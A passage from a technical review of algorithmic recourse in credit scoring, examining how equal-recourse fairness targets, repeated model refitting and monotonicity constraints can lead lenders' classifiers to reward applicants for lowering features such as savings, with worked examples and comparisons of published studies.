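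A fixed classifier cannot reverse, so an applicant whose plan involves saving more will not later find that the lender penalises savings. But the long-term target, like the recourse gap, does not distinguish between one group improving and the other getting worse. If everyone in one group has savings of 1 and everyone in the other has savings of 3, the distance between the groups is 2. It falls to zero if the first group saves more, but also if the second group runs its savings down. Other parts of the method, such as the choice of permitted changes, have to prevent a plan from lowering the second group's savings.

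A fixed classifier also leaves the lender exposed to gaming. In the second ending of the example, if the lender kept its original cut-off of 5, half of the borrowers it approves would continue to default. It would have a strong commercial reason to refit the classifier, so applicants could no longer rely on the plans they were following.

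## What do other studies of repeated recourse find?

Bell and colleagues found the inverted boundary in one simulation with synthetic applicants. Other researchers have modelled what happens when rejected people adapt, and mostly report a boundary that becomes stricter or gives less weight to the features people change. In most of these models, though, the boundary could not reverse. One theoretical example contains a reversal in a single feature.

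### Equal recourse over several rounds

The closest comparison is a simulation in Guldogan and colleagues' *Equal Improvability*, because it enforces equal recourse in every round. It has two groups of equal size, and each person has one score, normally distributed within each group. In each round, the top 20 per cent of the whole population count as qualified. The classifier accepts everyone who reaches their group's cut-off, and the equal-recourse version sets the two cut-offs to minimise the recourse gap while keeping errors to at most 10 per cent.

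Rejected people then raise their scores. Someone at a distance d below the cut-off gains

effort = 1 / (d + 0.25)²

so people try less hard the further they have to go. The gain is 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.20 at a distance of 2. Just below the cut-off it is almost 16, far more than anyone there needs. Everyone within about 0.84 of the cut-off passes it in one round. Guldogan and colleagues then compute each group's new mean and standard deviation, treat the scores as normally distributed again, and choose new cut-offs.

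They judge long-term fairness by the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions, which is half the area between the two curves. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They tried four starting points:

| Case | First group: mean, standard deviation | Second group: mean, standard deviation | Starting distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.55 |
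| 2 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.68 |

In cases 1, 2 and 4, equal recourse brought the groups closer together than a classifier trained only for accuracy. Guldogan and colleagues do not report the same advantage in case 3, where the groups differ only in spread. Their own criterion, equal improvability, reduced the distance between the groups faster.

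The benefit of equal recourse depends on how people respond. In a second version, where only people within 0.8 of their cut-off made any effort, equal recourse harmed long-term fairness. Effort was ln(1/(d + 0.2)²), where d is the distance from the cut-off, and zero wherever that formula gave a negative value. One group started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the other with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and half the population counted as qualified.

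A worked example in the same paper suggests one way this can happen. Put into convenient units, a third of group A have scores between −20 and −19, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Group B is spread evenly between −2 and 1. Anyone who scores 0 or more is qualified, and rejected people within 1 point of their cut-off raise their scores by 1. A lender can equalise recourse by setting the cut-off at −18.5 for A and 0 for B, which leaves the rejected members of both groups 1 point away on average. (The paper's cut-off for A is −18 in these units, which would leave A's rejected members 1.5 points away, but the effect on the groups is the same.)

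All the ordinary members of A now get loans, including the unqualified ones, so they have no reason to improve. B's near-misses improve, and the distance between the groups doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. With a cut-off of 0 for both groups, near-misses in both improve and the distance stays at 1/3.

In this simulation, equal recourse does harm by being too lenient to one group. It could not have rewarded lower scores, because the simulation's rule always accepts high scores and effort is never negative. Many people overshoot the cut-off by a wide margin, but none are gaming the classifier, because the qualified people are by definition those with the highest scores.

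### Rising standards when places are limited

In *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) refitted logistic regressions and small neural networks over many rounds without a fairness penalty. Endogenous drift occurs when the model itself causes the data to change.

In each round, applicants come partly from the previous round's population and partly from the original one. Some of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, change their features to raise their scores. The system accepts the k highest scorers and rejects everyone else, and these decisions become the training labels for the next model. In the experiments, k was half the number of applicants.

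The models tended towards a *higher standard*, meaning they gave the same people lower average scores. Suppose a rejected applicant saves more, but k others still score higher. Her record now combines higher savings with a rejection, so the next model gives the same savings a lower score. Liu and colleagues prove that such failed attempts raise the standard of a logistic regression if the feature and its weight are both positive. When a successful applicant displaces someone else, the standard rises if the displaced person's feature value was close to the newcomer's improved value, and falls if it was less than half the newcomer's original value.

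The experiments used one synthetic dataset and two credit datasets. To track how the standard for acceptance changed, Liu and colleagues applied each new model to a fixed sample of the original population. The initial models generally accepted more than one person for every two they rejected. After a few rounds, the ratio of acceptances to rejections was close to zero in most cases, and the highest was about one to four. People who changed nothing were therefore very likely to be rejected.

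The table shows the average recourse cost and the share of people who changed their features but were rejected by the next model:

| Dataset | Cost, logistic | Failed, logistic | Cost, neural network | Failed, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.60 | 32% | 1.46 | 65% |
| Credit | 0.98 | 34% | 1.24 | 46% |
| UCI credit | 0.75 | 31% | 1.22 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that favours applicants who are unlike one another and discourages large changes to the model between rounds. With logistic regression, it cut the average cost of recourse to 0.15, 0.42 and 0.18 on the three datasets, but raised the failure rates to 41, 43 and 45 per cent.

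These experiments provide little evidence about whether a boundary would reverse when a lender has repayment records. Their labels come from the model's own ranking, so whoever scores highest counts as a good applicant. If the model gives higher scores to people with savings, the next set of records will label them as successful even if many of them would default, so gaming cannot produce evidence against high scorers.

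The result helps in interpreting Bell and colleagues' simulation, which also accepts a fixed number of top scorers. They don't describe where their labels came from. If the labels also came from the model's ranking, refitting alone would probably raise the standard, and the reversal would more likely be due to the recourse penalty.

### Why recourse can raise the error rate

When a classifier predicts real outcomes, recourse can make it less accurate, even if it is a good classifier. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) prove this for the most accurate classifier possible in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. The smallest change that gets a rejected person accepted moves them only as far as the boundary, where the outcome is least certain.

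Suppose a lender rejects 100 people who each have a 20 per cent chance of repaying. On average, 20 of these rejections are mistakes. All 100 then move to the boundary, where applicants normally have a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender accepts them.

| What happens to their chance of repaying | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| It rises to 50 per cent | 20 | 50 |
| It stays at 20 per cent | 20 | 80 |

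Fokkema and colleagues call the first case *compliant* and the second *defiant*. The defiant case includes gaming, but they avoid that word because people may follow the advice in good faith. The error rate rises in both cases, even though everyone in the compliant case has become a better borrower. The theorem gives equal weight to a default and a wrongful rejection, so more errors doesn't necessarily mean people are worse off. In the compliant case, 50 people repay loans they would not otherwise have received.

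In an example with two overlapping normal distributions, recourse raised the error rate from 12 to 31 per cent in the compliant case and to 50 per cent in the defiant one. Fokkema and colleagues also used census data about income to test ten classifiers with three methods of generating advice. The estimated error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. With one common method, the error of a logistic regression rose from 21 to 30 per cent. In the census tests, they assumed the compliant case and used a second model to estimate each person's outcome after the change.

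The error rate can fall if the original classifier is poor. This may have happened in a credit dataset, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. Only 7 per cent of people in that dataset belonged to the unfavourable class, and several classifiers did worse than accepting everyone.

A lender that expects people to seek recourse can compensate in advance by making its boundary stricter. Suppose everyone within a distance D of a straight boundary will move to it. If the lender makes the boundary stricter by D, it accepts the same people it would have accepted without recourse. In the defiant case, the only effect is that some of them must do extra work. In the compliant case, some must become safer borrowers before they are accepted, which can lower the error rate.

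This adjustment shifts the boundary without changing any feature's weight, so it cannot reverse a weight's sign. The main theorems assume a fixed classifier, which also rules out a reversal. But they show that recourse makes a lender's decisions less accurate, which would give the lender a reason to refit.

### When advice survives refitting

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) refit a model once, on a mixture of the original records and records of people who followed its advice. They call advice *performatively valid* if the refitted model still accepts everyone the original model would accept, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

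One analysis separates the causes of an outcome from its effects. For a software job, a relevant degree is a cause of being qualified. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an effect, because good programmers tend to post more. Applicants can also fake this activity with tools that post automatically. If there are no unobserved common causes, advice can stop working only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, or if an effect influenced who received which advice.

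König and colleagues illustrate the first with a psychiatric clinic that decides whether a patient can safely spend a day outside, using a long-term score and a quick mood test. Suppose higher values are better on both and the clinic accepts patients whose two scores add up to at least 0. Rejected patients change their test answers just enough to reach the boundary, which doesn't make them safer. The test becomes less informative, so refitting turns the boundary towards a rule that uses only the long-term score. The clinic then rejects patients with a negative long-term score again.

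The boundary rotates here without a fairness penalty. But the patients stop exactly at the boundary, so those who changed their answers never score higher on the test than accepted patients with the same long-term score. Refitting therefore reduces the test's weight but gives the clinic no reason to make that weight negative.

In the second example, half of the applicants for a job have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without one are active only if they are qualified. The employer accepts applicants from any category in which at least half are qualified.

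It therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they earn degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18 per cent of them. The following table shows what happens when these people make up a fifth of the records used for refitting:

| Degree | Active on GitHub | Qualified, original records | Original decision | Qualified, mixed records | Decision after refitting |
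|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | Reject | 0% | Reject |
| No | Yes | 100% | Accept | 100% | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | Accept | 43% | Reject |

After refitting, the employer rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start. It still accepts applicants who are active on GitHub and have no degree. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the new rule is equivalent to accepting people whose GitHub activity minus degree is at least 0.5, so the degree now has a negative weight.

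This is a boundary inversion in one feature, after a single refit and with no recourse penalty. It happens without gaming, since earning a degree makes some people qualified and nobody less so. But the people who earn degrees are much less likely to be qualified than the people who already had them, so the refitted classifier counts a degree against an applicant. Nobody can undo a degree, but if the feature were savings, the new rule would reward applicants for spending them.

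König and colleagues identify conditions under which advice to change only causes remains valid. One is that the hidden influences are drawn again after people act, as when a patient's mood differs on another day. In the employment example, by contrast, each person's autonomy stays the same. The advice also remains valid if hidden influences persist but enter the equations in certain simple ways, such as being added to the other terms.

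They also ran experiments on five kinds of synthetic data and on college records used to predict first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the effect was easier to change, so methods that looked for the easiest way to gain acceptance recommended changing the effect. In the college data, the acceptance rate among people who followed this advice fell by nearly 80 per cent after the model was refitted. People who followed advice to change the cause kept their acceptance rate in every setting. These experiments also refitted the model only once, so they do not show whether a boundary would settle, keep rotating or reverse.

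### Competition for a fixed share of places

Repeated refitting can also make recourse impossible even when it reverses no weight. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models a contest such as university admissions, where only a fixed share of candidates can succeed and the selector has no record of true outcomes. In each round, the selector finds the group of the required size whose average features are furthest from zero, and uses those averages, multiplied by a constant, as weights. The successful candidates' features therefore determine both the standard and the direction in which everyone else has to move.

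Rejected candidates raise the feature they can change, weighing a higher score against the effort. The least effort that wins acceptance costs

cost = (shortfall in score)² / (2 × ‖w‖²)

where w contains only the weights of features that people can change. If there is one such feature and its weight halves, a candidate with the same shortfall faces four times the cost. If its weight reaches zero, no amount of effort is enough.

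In a case study, candidates could not change their grades but could raise their scores on the GRE, an admissions test with a maximum of 340. Scores rose during the first 20 rounds, then levelled off over the next 20 as candidates approached the maximum. The decision boundary became steeper, so grades counted for more relative to GRE scores.

If the selector used raw scores, the weighting formula would not suggest that rotation, because a higher average GRE score among successful candidates would increase the weight on GRE. The result may depend on how Yang and Zhu scaled the scores or on changes in who was selected. Their theory does allow a stable state in which selection depends only on features that nobody can change, leaving a lasting gap between accepted and rejected candidates.

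In this model, the boundary cannot rotate past the point where extra work stops helping a candidate. Yang and Zhu assume that the feature that candidates can change has a positive weight while they are responding, and do not allow negative effort, so no candidate can benefit from doing worse.

### Borrowers whose scores change after a decision

People's features can also change because of the decision itself. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a borrower's score as rising by a fixed amount after repayment and falling by a fixed amount after default. In the lending version, rejection leaves the score unchanged. The lender sets a cut-off for each group by weighing its own losses against a fairness measure based on rejections. It then applies the same cut-offs to the changed population.

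Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender which gives little weight to fairness can do worse than one which gives it more. This happens if lending to borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group costs the lender less, on average, than rejecting them. A fairer policy then improves the lender's loss, the fairness of the outcome, or both, without worsening either. The result applies most directly when fairness means reducing the burden on the worst-off group. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may reject more of the advantaged group, so its gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other.

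They tested this on US credit scores between 300 and 850, using a sample that was 88 per cent white and 12 per cent Black. The records showed how often people with each score avoided falling 90 days or more behind on a payment over the next 18 months. When the lender counted only the gains and losses on loans it made, policies with small fairness weights did worse than fairer ones after scores had changed. Avoiding this required a larger fairness weight when the rise in scores after repayment was larger relative to the fall after default.

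The lender can gain even when borrowers become worse off. Suppose it treats wrongful rejections and defaults as equally bad, and an applicant has a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The lender has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong whether it approves or rejects her. If she gets a loan, defaults, and her chance of repaying next time falls to 20 per cent, the lender can reject her with only a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Its decisions have become more accurate because she has become less likely to repay. A lender that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss that applicants' features are getting worse.

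Valdrighi and colleagues do not model recourse, because people in their simulation do not choose how their scores change. The lender also keeps its cut-offs fixed and always accepts the higher scores, so the boundary cannot reverse.

### Which studies could have shown an inversion?

| Study | Enforces equal recourse | Refits the model | Allows a weight to change sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Yes | Repeatedly | Yes |
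| *Equal Improvability* | Yes | Repeatedly | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Repeatedly | Not in the proof; possible in the experiments, but the labels discourage it |
| Fokkema and colleagues | No | Not in the main theorems | No |
| König and colleagues | No | Once | Yes, and it happens in one example |
| Yang and Zhu | No | Repeatedly | No |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | No | No | No |

Only Bell and colleagues' simulation combines all three properties, so the other studies are not failed replications of its result. Guldogan and colleagues come closest, but they adjust cut-offs on a single score without changing its direction, whereas Gupta and colleagues' method can change the weight of every feature.

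## Would a different fairness target avoid the problem?

A rule that rewards lower savings can satisfy equal recourse because the recourse gap measures how far rejected applicants have to move, in any direction. Researchers have proposed other targets, mostly to fix different faults, such as the gap's sensitivity to outliers. None of the targets below rules out rewarding applicants for worsening their features, but some give the lender less reason to do so.

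### Equal improvability

*Equal Improvability* adopts Chen and colleagues' distinction between improvable and manipulable features, and counts only changes to improvable ones, such as salary, as effort. A classifier f accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.5. For an effort budget δ, the criterion is that

P(max f(x + Δx) ≥ 0.5 | f(x) < 0.5, group z)

has the same value for every group z. The maximum covers all changes Δx to improvable features whose size is at most δ. The formula gives the share of a group's rejected members who could win acceptance within the budget.

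Training minimises (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × U, where U is a penalty for unequal shares. A count of people changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so Guldogan and colleagues tried three smooth substitutes. All three start from the best score that each rejected person could reach within the budget:

- the squared covariance between those best scores and group membership
- the difference in shares, with each share estimated from a smoothed curve of the best scores
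- the difference between groups in how far the best scores fall short of certain acceptance, measured by the prediction loss

The third penalty worked best on a synthetic dataset of 20,000 people. It cut the largest difference between one group's share and the overall share from 0.117 to 0.002, while the error rate rose from 0.221 to 0.246. Gupta and colleagues' method cut the same difference only to 0.036, with an error rate of 0.235. The third penalty also cut the difference from 0.041 to 0.015 on German credit data and from 0.031 to 0.006 on Californian income data. The error rate rose by less than two percentage points on both.

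The formula lets improvable features change in either direction, although the word "improvable" suggests that people can only get better. For a linear classifier, the best use of the budget is to move each improvable feature in the direction of its weight's sign. If savings, one of the four improvable features in the German data, have a negative weight, the best effort is to spend them, and anyone who could get a loan that way counts as able to improve.

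A reversed rule can also pass. In the two-group example, suppose the lender accepts members of group A who score below 0 and members of group B who score below 1. By symmetry, 38 per cent of the rejected members of each group could be accepted if they lowered their scores by half a point.

Equal improvability can even force a negative weight. Take the four past borrowers whose incomes and savings, in thousands of dollars, were (30, 10) and (50, 20) in group A and (40, 20) and (60, 30) in group B, where the poorer borrower in each group defaulted. With an effort budget of 10:

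| Rule for acceptance | Distance, A's defaulter | Distance, B's defaulter | Same share within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| income ≥ 45 | 15.00 | 5.00 | No |
| 2 × income − savings ≥ 70 | 8.94 | 4.47 | Yes |
| income − savings ≥ 25 | 3.54 | 3.54 | Yes |

An accurate linear rule passes only if it has a negative weight. Without one, A's defaulter is at least 10 further from acceptance than B's, so the budget cannot cover the distance. B's defaulter can always reach acceptance, because an accurate rule must accept the borrower at (50, 20), who has the same savings and only 10 more income. With a budget of 20, both defaulters can reach acceptance under the ordinary rule, so the lender has no reason to tilt it. Equal recourse would still penalise that rule, because the two distances differ.

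Taking savings off the list of improvable features does not help. Under the last rule in the table, each defaulter could then qualify by earning 5 more, so the rule still passes. The list determines which changes the lender measures, but applicants can still spend their savings. Counting only increases has the same weakness. It also lets a completely reversed rule pass, because nobody could qualify under that rule by raising their score, so the share would be zero in every group.

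### Bounded effort

An earlier criterion, *bounded effort*, comes from Heidari and colleagues (2019). In the version that Guldogan and colleagues use for comparison, it equalises the share of all members of each group who are rejected but could be accepted within the budget. Equal improvability uses the share of rejected members only, so the bounded effort share equals the equal improvability share multiplied by the group's rejection rate.

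The two criteria can disagree about which group is better off. In the two-group example with a shared cut-off of 0.5 and an effort of half a point, B has the larger share of rejected members within reach. But A is better off on the bounded-effort measure, with 19 per cent against 15 per cent for B, only because the lender rejects far more of A's members.

The bounded-effort share is the equal-improvability share multiplied by the rejection rate, so a classifier that satisfies any two of equal improvability, bounded effort and equal acceptance rates must satisfy the third. Guldogan and colleagues also show that when the proportion of qualified people differs between groups, the best boundary for bounded effort rotates a long way, while the best boundary for equal improvability hardly moves.

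Bounded effort can sacrifice less accuracy than equal improvability, though. In one of their examples, the rule that makes no mistakes satisfies bounded effort, while the most accurate rule for equal improvability also accepts unqualified people who make up a quarter of the smaller group. Neither criterion depends on the direction in which applicants must change their features. The reversed rule with cut-offs of 0 and 1 also satisfies bounded effort, with 19 per cent of each group within reach of acceptance.

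### Fairness of causal recourse

Von Kügelgen and colleagues object that distance misstates effort because it ignores links between features, such as the one between income and savings. Suppose a lender requires income plus savings of at least 70, and two applicants are both 10 short. One saves 30 per cent of any raise, so she needs to earn only 7.7 more. The other sends any spare money to relatives, so she needs to earn the full 10. If savings habits differ between groups in this way, one group will need more effort than the other to cover the same distance.

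Their remedy is to calculate recourse cost with a causal model. For each rejected person, they look for the least costly action that would lead to acceptance, taking into account its effects on other features. Their group criterion requires the average cost to be the same in every group. Their individual criterion requires each person's cost to be the same as if they had belonged to another group, and they measure unfairness as the largest difference between those two costs for anyone in the data.

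The individual criterion detects unfairness that the group averages miss. Suppose acceptance depends on a single yes-or-no feature that half of each group has. Suppose also that each person's value would have been reversed if they had belonged to the other group. The average cost of recourse is the same in both groups, but every rejected person would have been accepted as a member of the other group.

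In a case study of US incomes, the largest gap in average distance was between older American men and older foreign women, while the largest gap in average causal cost was between older American and older foreign women. The largest individual difference was for an older foreign woman who worked 25 hours a week. To be classified as a high earner, she would have had to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67.0. Had she been an American man, she could have gone to professional school and taken a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5. These costs appear to add hours and education levels in their original units, since 92 − 25 = 67. An extra hour a week then counts as much as an extra level of education, so much of the difference may come from the choice of units.

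Adding the causal criteria to training is difficult, because the cost depends on a search over every combination of features a person might change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead restrict what the classifier can use. They prove that if it uses only features that group membership does not affect, and both the available actions and their costs are independent of group, individual unfairness is zero. They also tried adding the background factors behind the excluded features, meaning the part of each feature that group membership does not explain. These are results from a simulation with three features and linear causal links:

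| Support vector machine | Accuracy | Group gap in causal cost | Largest individual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 89.5% | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features unaffected by group | 67.4% | 0.17 | 0 |
| The same, plus background factors | 89.6% | 0.70 | 0 |

The classifier in the last row had the true background factors from the simulation, so its apparent fairness without a trade-off may not carry over to real lending. A lender would have to infer those factors using assumptions it could not test. The last row also has the largest gap between the groups' average costs, so a lender that met the individual criterion could still fail the group criterion.

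Restricting the inputs removes one cause of worsening, because training no longer includes a penalty that tilts the boundary to close the gap. But the proof holds for any weights on the remaining features, even the exact opposite of the accurate ones. The causal model covers how features affect one another, not how they affect repayment. Under the rule that subtracts savings from income, spending savings can be an applicant's easiest way to qualify. The causal calculation would then measure her recourse by that change, even though it worsens her features.

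The individual criterion can also be impossible to meet. Guldogan and colleagues show that if scores are normally distributed with different variances in two groups, the largest individual difference is infinite. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and both groups have their cut-off at the mean. Someone three standard deviations below the mean needs to gain 3 in one group and 6 in the other. At ten standard deviations the figures are 10 and 20, and the difference keeps growing. Moving the cut-offs shifts the difference by the same amount at every distance from the mean, so no pair of finite cut-offs can stop it from growing. Guldogan and colleagues ignored everyone more than three standard deviations from the mean to get a usable number. In a real dataset the largest difference is finite, but it can depend on one extreme applicant. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that where groups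 differ in spread, changing people's circumstances, for instance with subsidies, may work better than changing the classifier.

### Lowering the burden on qualified people

Barrainkua and colleagues aim to reduce *social burden*, the expected recourse cost for a qualified member of a group, rather than to achieve equality. Their method, MISOB, retrains the classifier with extra weight on the qualified people it rejects.

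They tested it on US census data, with groups defined by race and three ways of finding the change each rejected person needs:

| How the method finds the change | Burden on worst-off group, ordinary | Burden on worst-off group, MISOB | Gap in burden, ordinary | Gap in burden, MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search in widening spheres | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Gradient descent | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
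| Generative model of realistic applicants | 6.25 | 4.03 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The burden on the worst-off group fell by about a third in each case, while overall accuracy stayed at 81 or 82 per cent. In the group with the lowest acceptance rate for qualified people, that rate rose from 27 per cent to between 48 and 59 per cent. Both groups gained, but the gaps widened because the better-off group gained more. A lender aiming for equality would therefore count this as a step backwards.

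The method does not use groups, so the researchers could also check combinations of race and gender, and the burden on the worst-off combination fell too. Accuracy dropped once α, the strength of the reweighting, exceeded 0.5. The researchers have no proof that the repeated retraining converges, and they leave the effects of later refitting to future work.

MISOB is less likely than equal recourse to move the boundary. In the four-borrower example, the ordinary rule accepts both people who repaid, so the social burden is zero, every weight stays at 1, and the lender keeps a rule that ignores savings. In the refitting example where four of ten defaulters overshot to a score of 7, a penalty on the recourse gap could reverse the boundary, but MISOB would keep the more accurate rule because that rule already accepts everyone who repays. Once six defaulters have overshot, though, the reversed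 rule is more accurate and also accepts everyone who repays, so social burden is no reason to prefer the original.

The reweighting can also reverse the decision rule when some people who would repay have low scores, perhaps because of past exclusion. Suppose five people score 6 and would repay, six score 4 and would default, and four score 2 and would repay. Accepting scores of 5 and above makes four mistakes, and accepting scores of 3 and below makes five. With α = 0.3, the four rejected repayers each get a weight of 1 + 0.3 × 15/4, or about 2.1. The first rule's mistakes now count as 8.5 and the second's still count as 5, so retraining reverses the rule. The five repayers who score 6 then have to lower their scores to get a loan. In the next round, they get the extra weight and the rule reverses again. A neural network trained in small steps might not switch this abruptly, but nothing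 in the method prevents it.

### Fairness in desirable effort

Efthymiou and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem by valuing some kinds of effort above others. In their model, an outside stakeholder, such as a regulator, gives each feature a positive *desirability score* and chooses how to measure the difference between groups in how much the rule encourages desirable effort. The decision-maker then picks a tolerance β and looks for the best rule that keeps this difference at or below β. The best rule can be the most accurate one or the one that leads to the highest average true quality after people respond to it.

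People in group g respond to a rule with weights w by making the effort

A⁻¹CᵀΠw

Here A is how difficult effort is for the group, C is how much effort on one feature spills over into others, and Π is how much of the rule the group can learn from its own members' results. If people know the whole rule and there are no spillovers, a group's effort on each feature equals the feature's weight divided by its difficulty for that group. If savings has a weight of 0.6, a group with a difficulty of 1 makes an effort of 0.6, and a group that finds saving twice as hard makes an effort of 0.3.

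The main theoretical result is a set of ceilings on the accuracy or average quality that the decision-maker gives up. For one common type of constraint, the ceiling on lost accuracy is

(H × the amount by which the best unconstrained rule exceeds the tolerance)²

where H is a constant that depends on the costs, the spillovers and what each group can learn. A lender that can estimate these can work out the worst case before it deploys a rule. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, ceilings of this kind followed the actual losses closely, while the more general ones for average quality were loose. In US income data, fairness cost the most accuracy when the groups differed in education, which was itself one of the desirable features.

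The desirability scores do not distinguish between raising a feature and lowering it. If every weight changes sign, each group's effort changes sign too, but the discrepancy stays the same under all three of the paper's example measures. Only the decision-maker's objective discourages such a reversal. Aiming for average quality helps because that objective includes the effect of people's responses on their true outcomes.

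Still, a strict tolerance can make a single weight negative. Suppose the accurate weights are 0.6 for both income and savings, people save 30 per cent of any extra income, and earning more is twice as hard for group A as for group B. Saving is equally hard for both, and both features have a desirability score of 1. The discrepancy is then 0.5 × |income weight + 0.3 × savings weight|, and these are the most accurate rules for three tolerances:

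| Tolerance | Weight on income | Weight on savings | Loss of accuracy (squared error in the weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0 | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

With zero tolerance, the rule equalises effort by giving neither group any reason to earn more. A lender that aimed for average quality would also give income a negative weight. If everyone's savings moved with their income as the model assumes, nobody would gain by earning less, because the drop in savings would cancel the benefit. But an applicant who cut both her hours and her spending, keeping her savings the same, would raise her score.

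To prevent rewards for lowering a desirable feature, a lender could also require that no group's effort on any such feature be negative. This condition would be easy to add to the optimisation because effort is a linear function of the weights, but it would protect applicants only to the extent that the estimates of costs and spillovers were right.

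## Can limits on the model or on the advice prevent it?

Fairness targets based on distance or effort don't specify which direction applicants should move, so a lender that wants to avoid rewarding lower savings has to control the direction some other way, for example by restricting the weights the classifier can learn.

### Requiring that more savings never hurt

A model is *monotonic* in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) writes the condition as f(xᵢ, x₋) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, x₋) for every c > 0, where xᵢ is the feature and x₋ is everything else. For a linear classifier, this means the feature's weight isn't negative. For harmful features, the constraint is reversed, so raising the feature never raises the score. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of credit models, bases the directions on economic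 reasoning and earlier research. Under its constraints, a higher income or credit score can't raise the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan or more payment delays can't lower it.

In the earlier example, the four past borrowers had incomes and savings, in thousands of dollars, of (30, 10) and (50, 20) in group A and (40, 20) and (60, 30) in group B. The poorer borrower in each group defaulted. If a linear rule rejects only the two defaulters and is monotonic, meaning it has no negative weights, its recourse gap is 10(w₁ + w₂)/√(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on income and savings. This gap is never less than 10, which is already the gap under the ordinary rule of accepting incomes of 45 or more. Monotonicity removes the reward for cutting savings, but it also prevents the lender from narrowing the gap with an accurate linear rule.

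A curved boundary doesn't help. Any increase in income and savings that would get A's defaulter accepted would also be more than enough for B's defaulter, who starts 10 ahead on both. B's distance is therefore always shorter. To close the gap, the lender has to give up something else:

| Rule for acceptance | Distance, A | Distance, B | Gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income ≥ 45 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Unequal recourse |
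| income − savings ≥ 25 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0 | Rewards lower savings |
| income ≥ 55 | 15 | 15 | 0 | Rejects A's good borrower |
| income ≥ 40 for A, ≥ 50 for B | 10 | 10 | 0 | Uses group membership |

The third rule is monotonic and satisfies equal recourse, but it makes group A worse off. It rejects everyone in A, including the borrower who repaid, and doesn't shorten A's average distance.

Monotonicity also prevents refitting from reversing a weight, though this can reduce accuracy. In the earlier hiring example, the refitted rule counted a degree against applicants who were active on GitHub. A monotonic rule would have to accept them and would have an error rate of 34 per cent instead of 26. If gaming has made a feature misleading, the constraint stops the lender from penalising that feature but doesn't make it informative again.

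A monotonicity constraint can have little effect on accuracy in ordinary credit data. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) describes a model that gave people 5–6 months behind on their bills a lower default score than people 2–3 months behind, because it copied the averages in its training data. Adding the constraint barely changed accuracy in the experiments with two features. The distortion didn't come from a fairness penalty, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by adding the constraint if it also wanted equal recourse.

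Constraining each feature separately can still leave a reward for worsening. Many lenders count late payments in bands, such as 30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 days or more. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) therefore requires that more late payments lower the score and that a longer overdue payment lowers it more. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) shows that a weak version of the second requirement isn't enough. Under one such model, a borrower with one late payment in each band could raise her score by leaving the 30–59 day payment unpaid for another month, which moved it into the 60–89 day band. A stronger constraint on pairs of features removes this reward.

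A score that is monotonic in every feature can still treat groups unequally. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that monotonicity constrains the direction of each feature's effect, not the error rates in different groups.

### What US credit law allows

The last rule in the table is accurate and monotonic and gives the groups equal recourse, but a US lender generally couldn't use it if the groups were defined by race or sex. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status when they evaluate creditworthiness, with limited exceptions that include some special-purpose credit programmes. A statistically sound scoring system may also use age, as long as it doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant. The regulation is less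 clear on whether a lender may use group membership only while training a model.

Regulation B also entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, so a lender can't just say that they failed to reach the qualifying score. However, under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that subtracts savings from income could therefore give "savings" as a reason, and most applicants would assume that they had saved too little. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that all credit models should be monotonic in the relevant features, because otherwise lenders can't give reasonable explanations for denials.

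### Training a classifier to encourage improvement

A monotonic classifier can still reward gaming. Chen and colleagues try to discourage gaming and encourage improvement by training a linear classifier to minimise

(error rate after people game as well as they can) + λ × (share of people still rejected after improving as well as they can)

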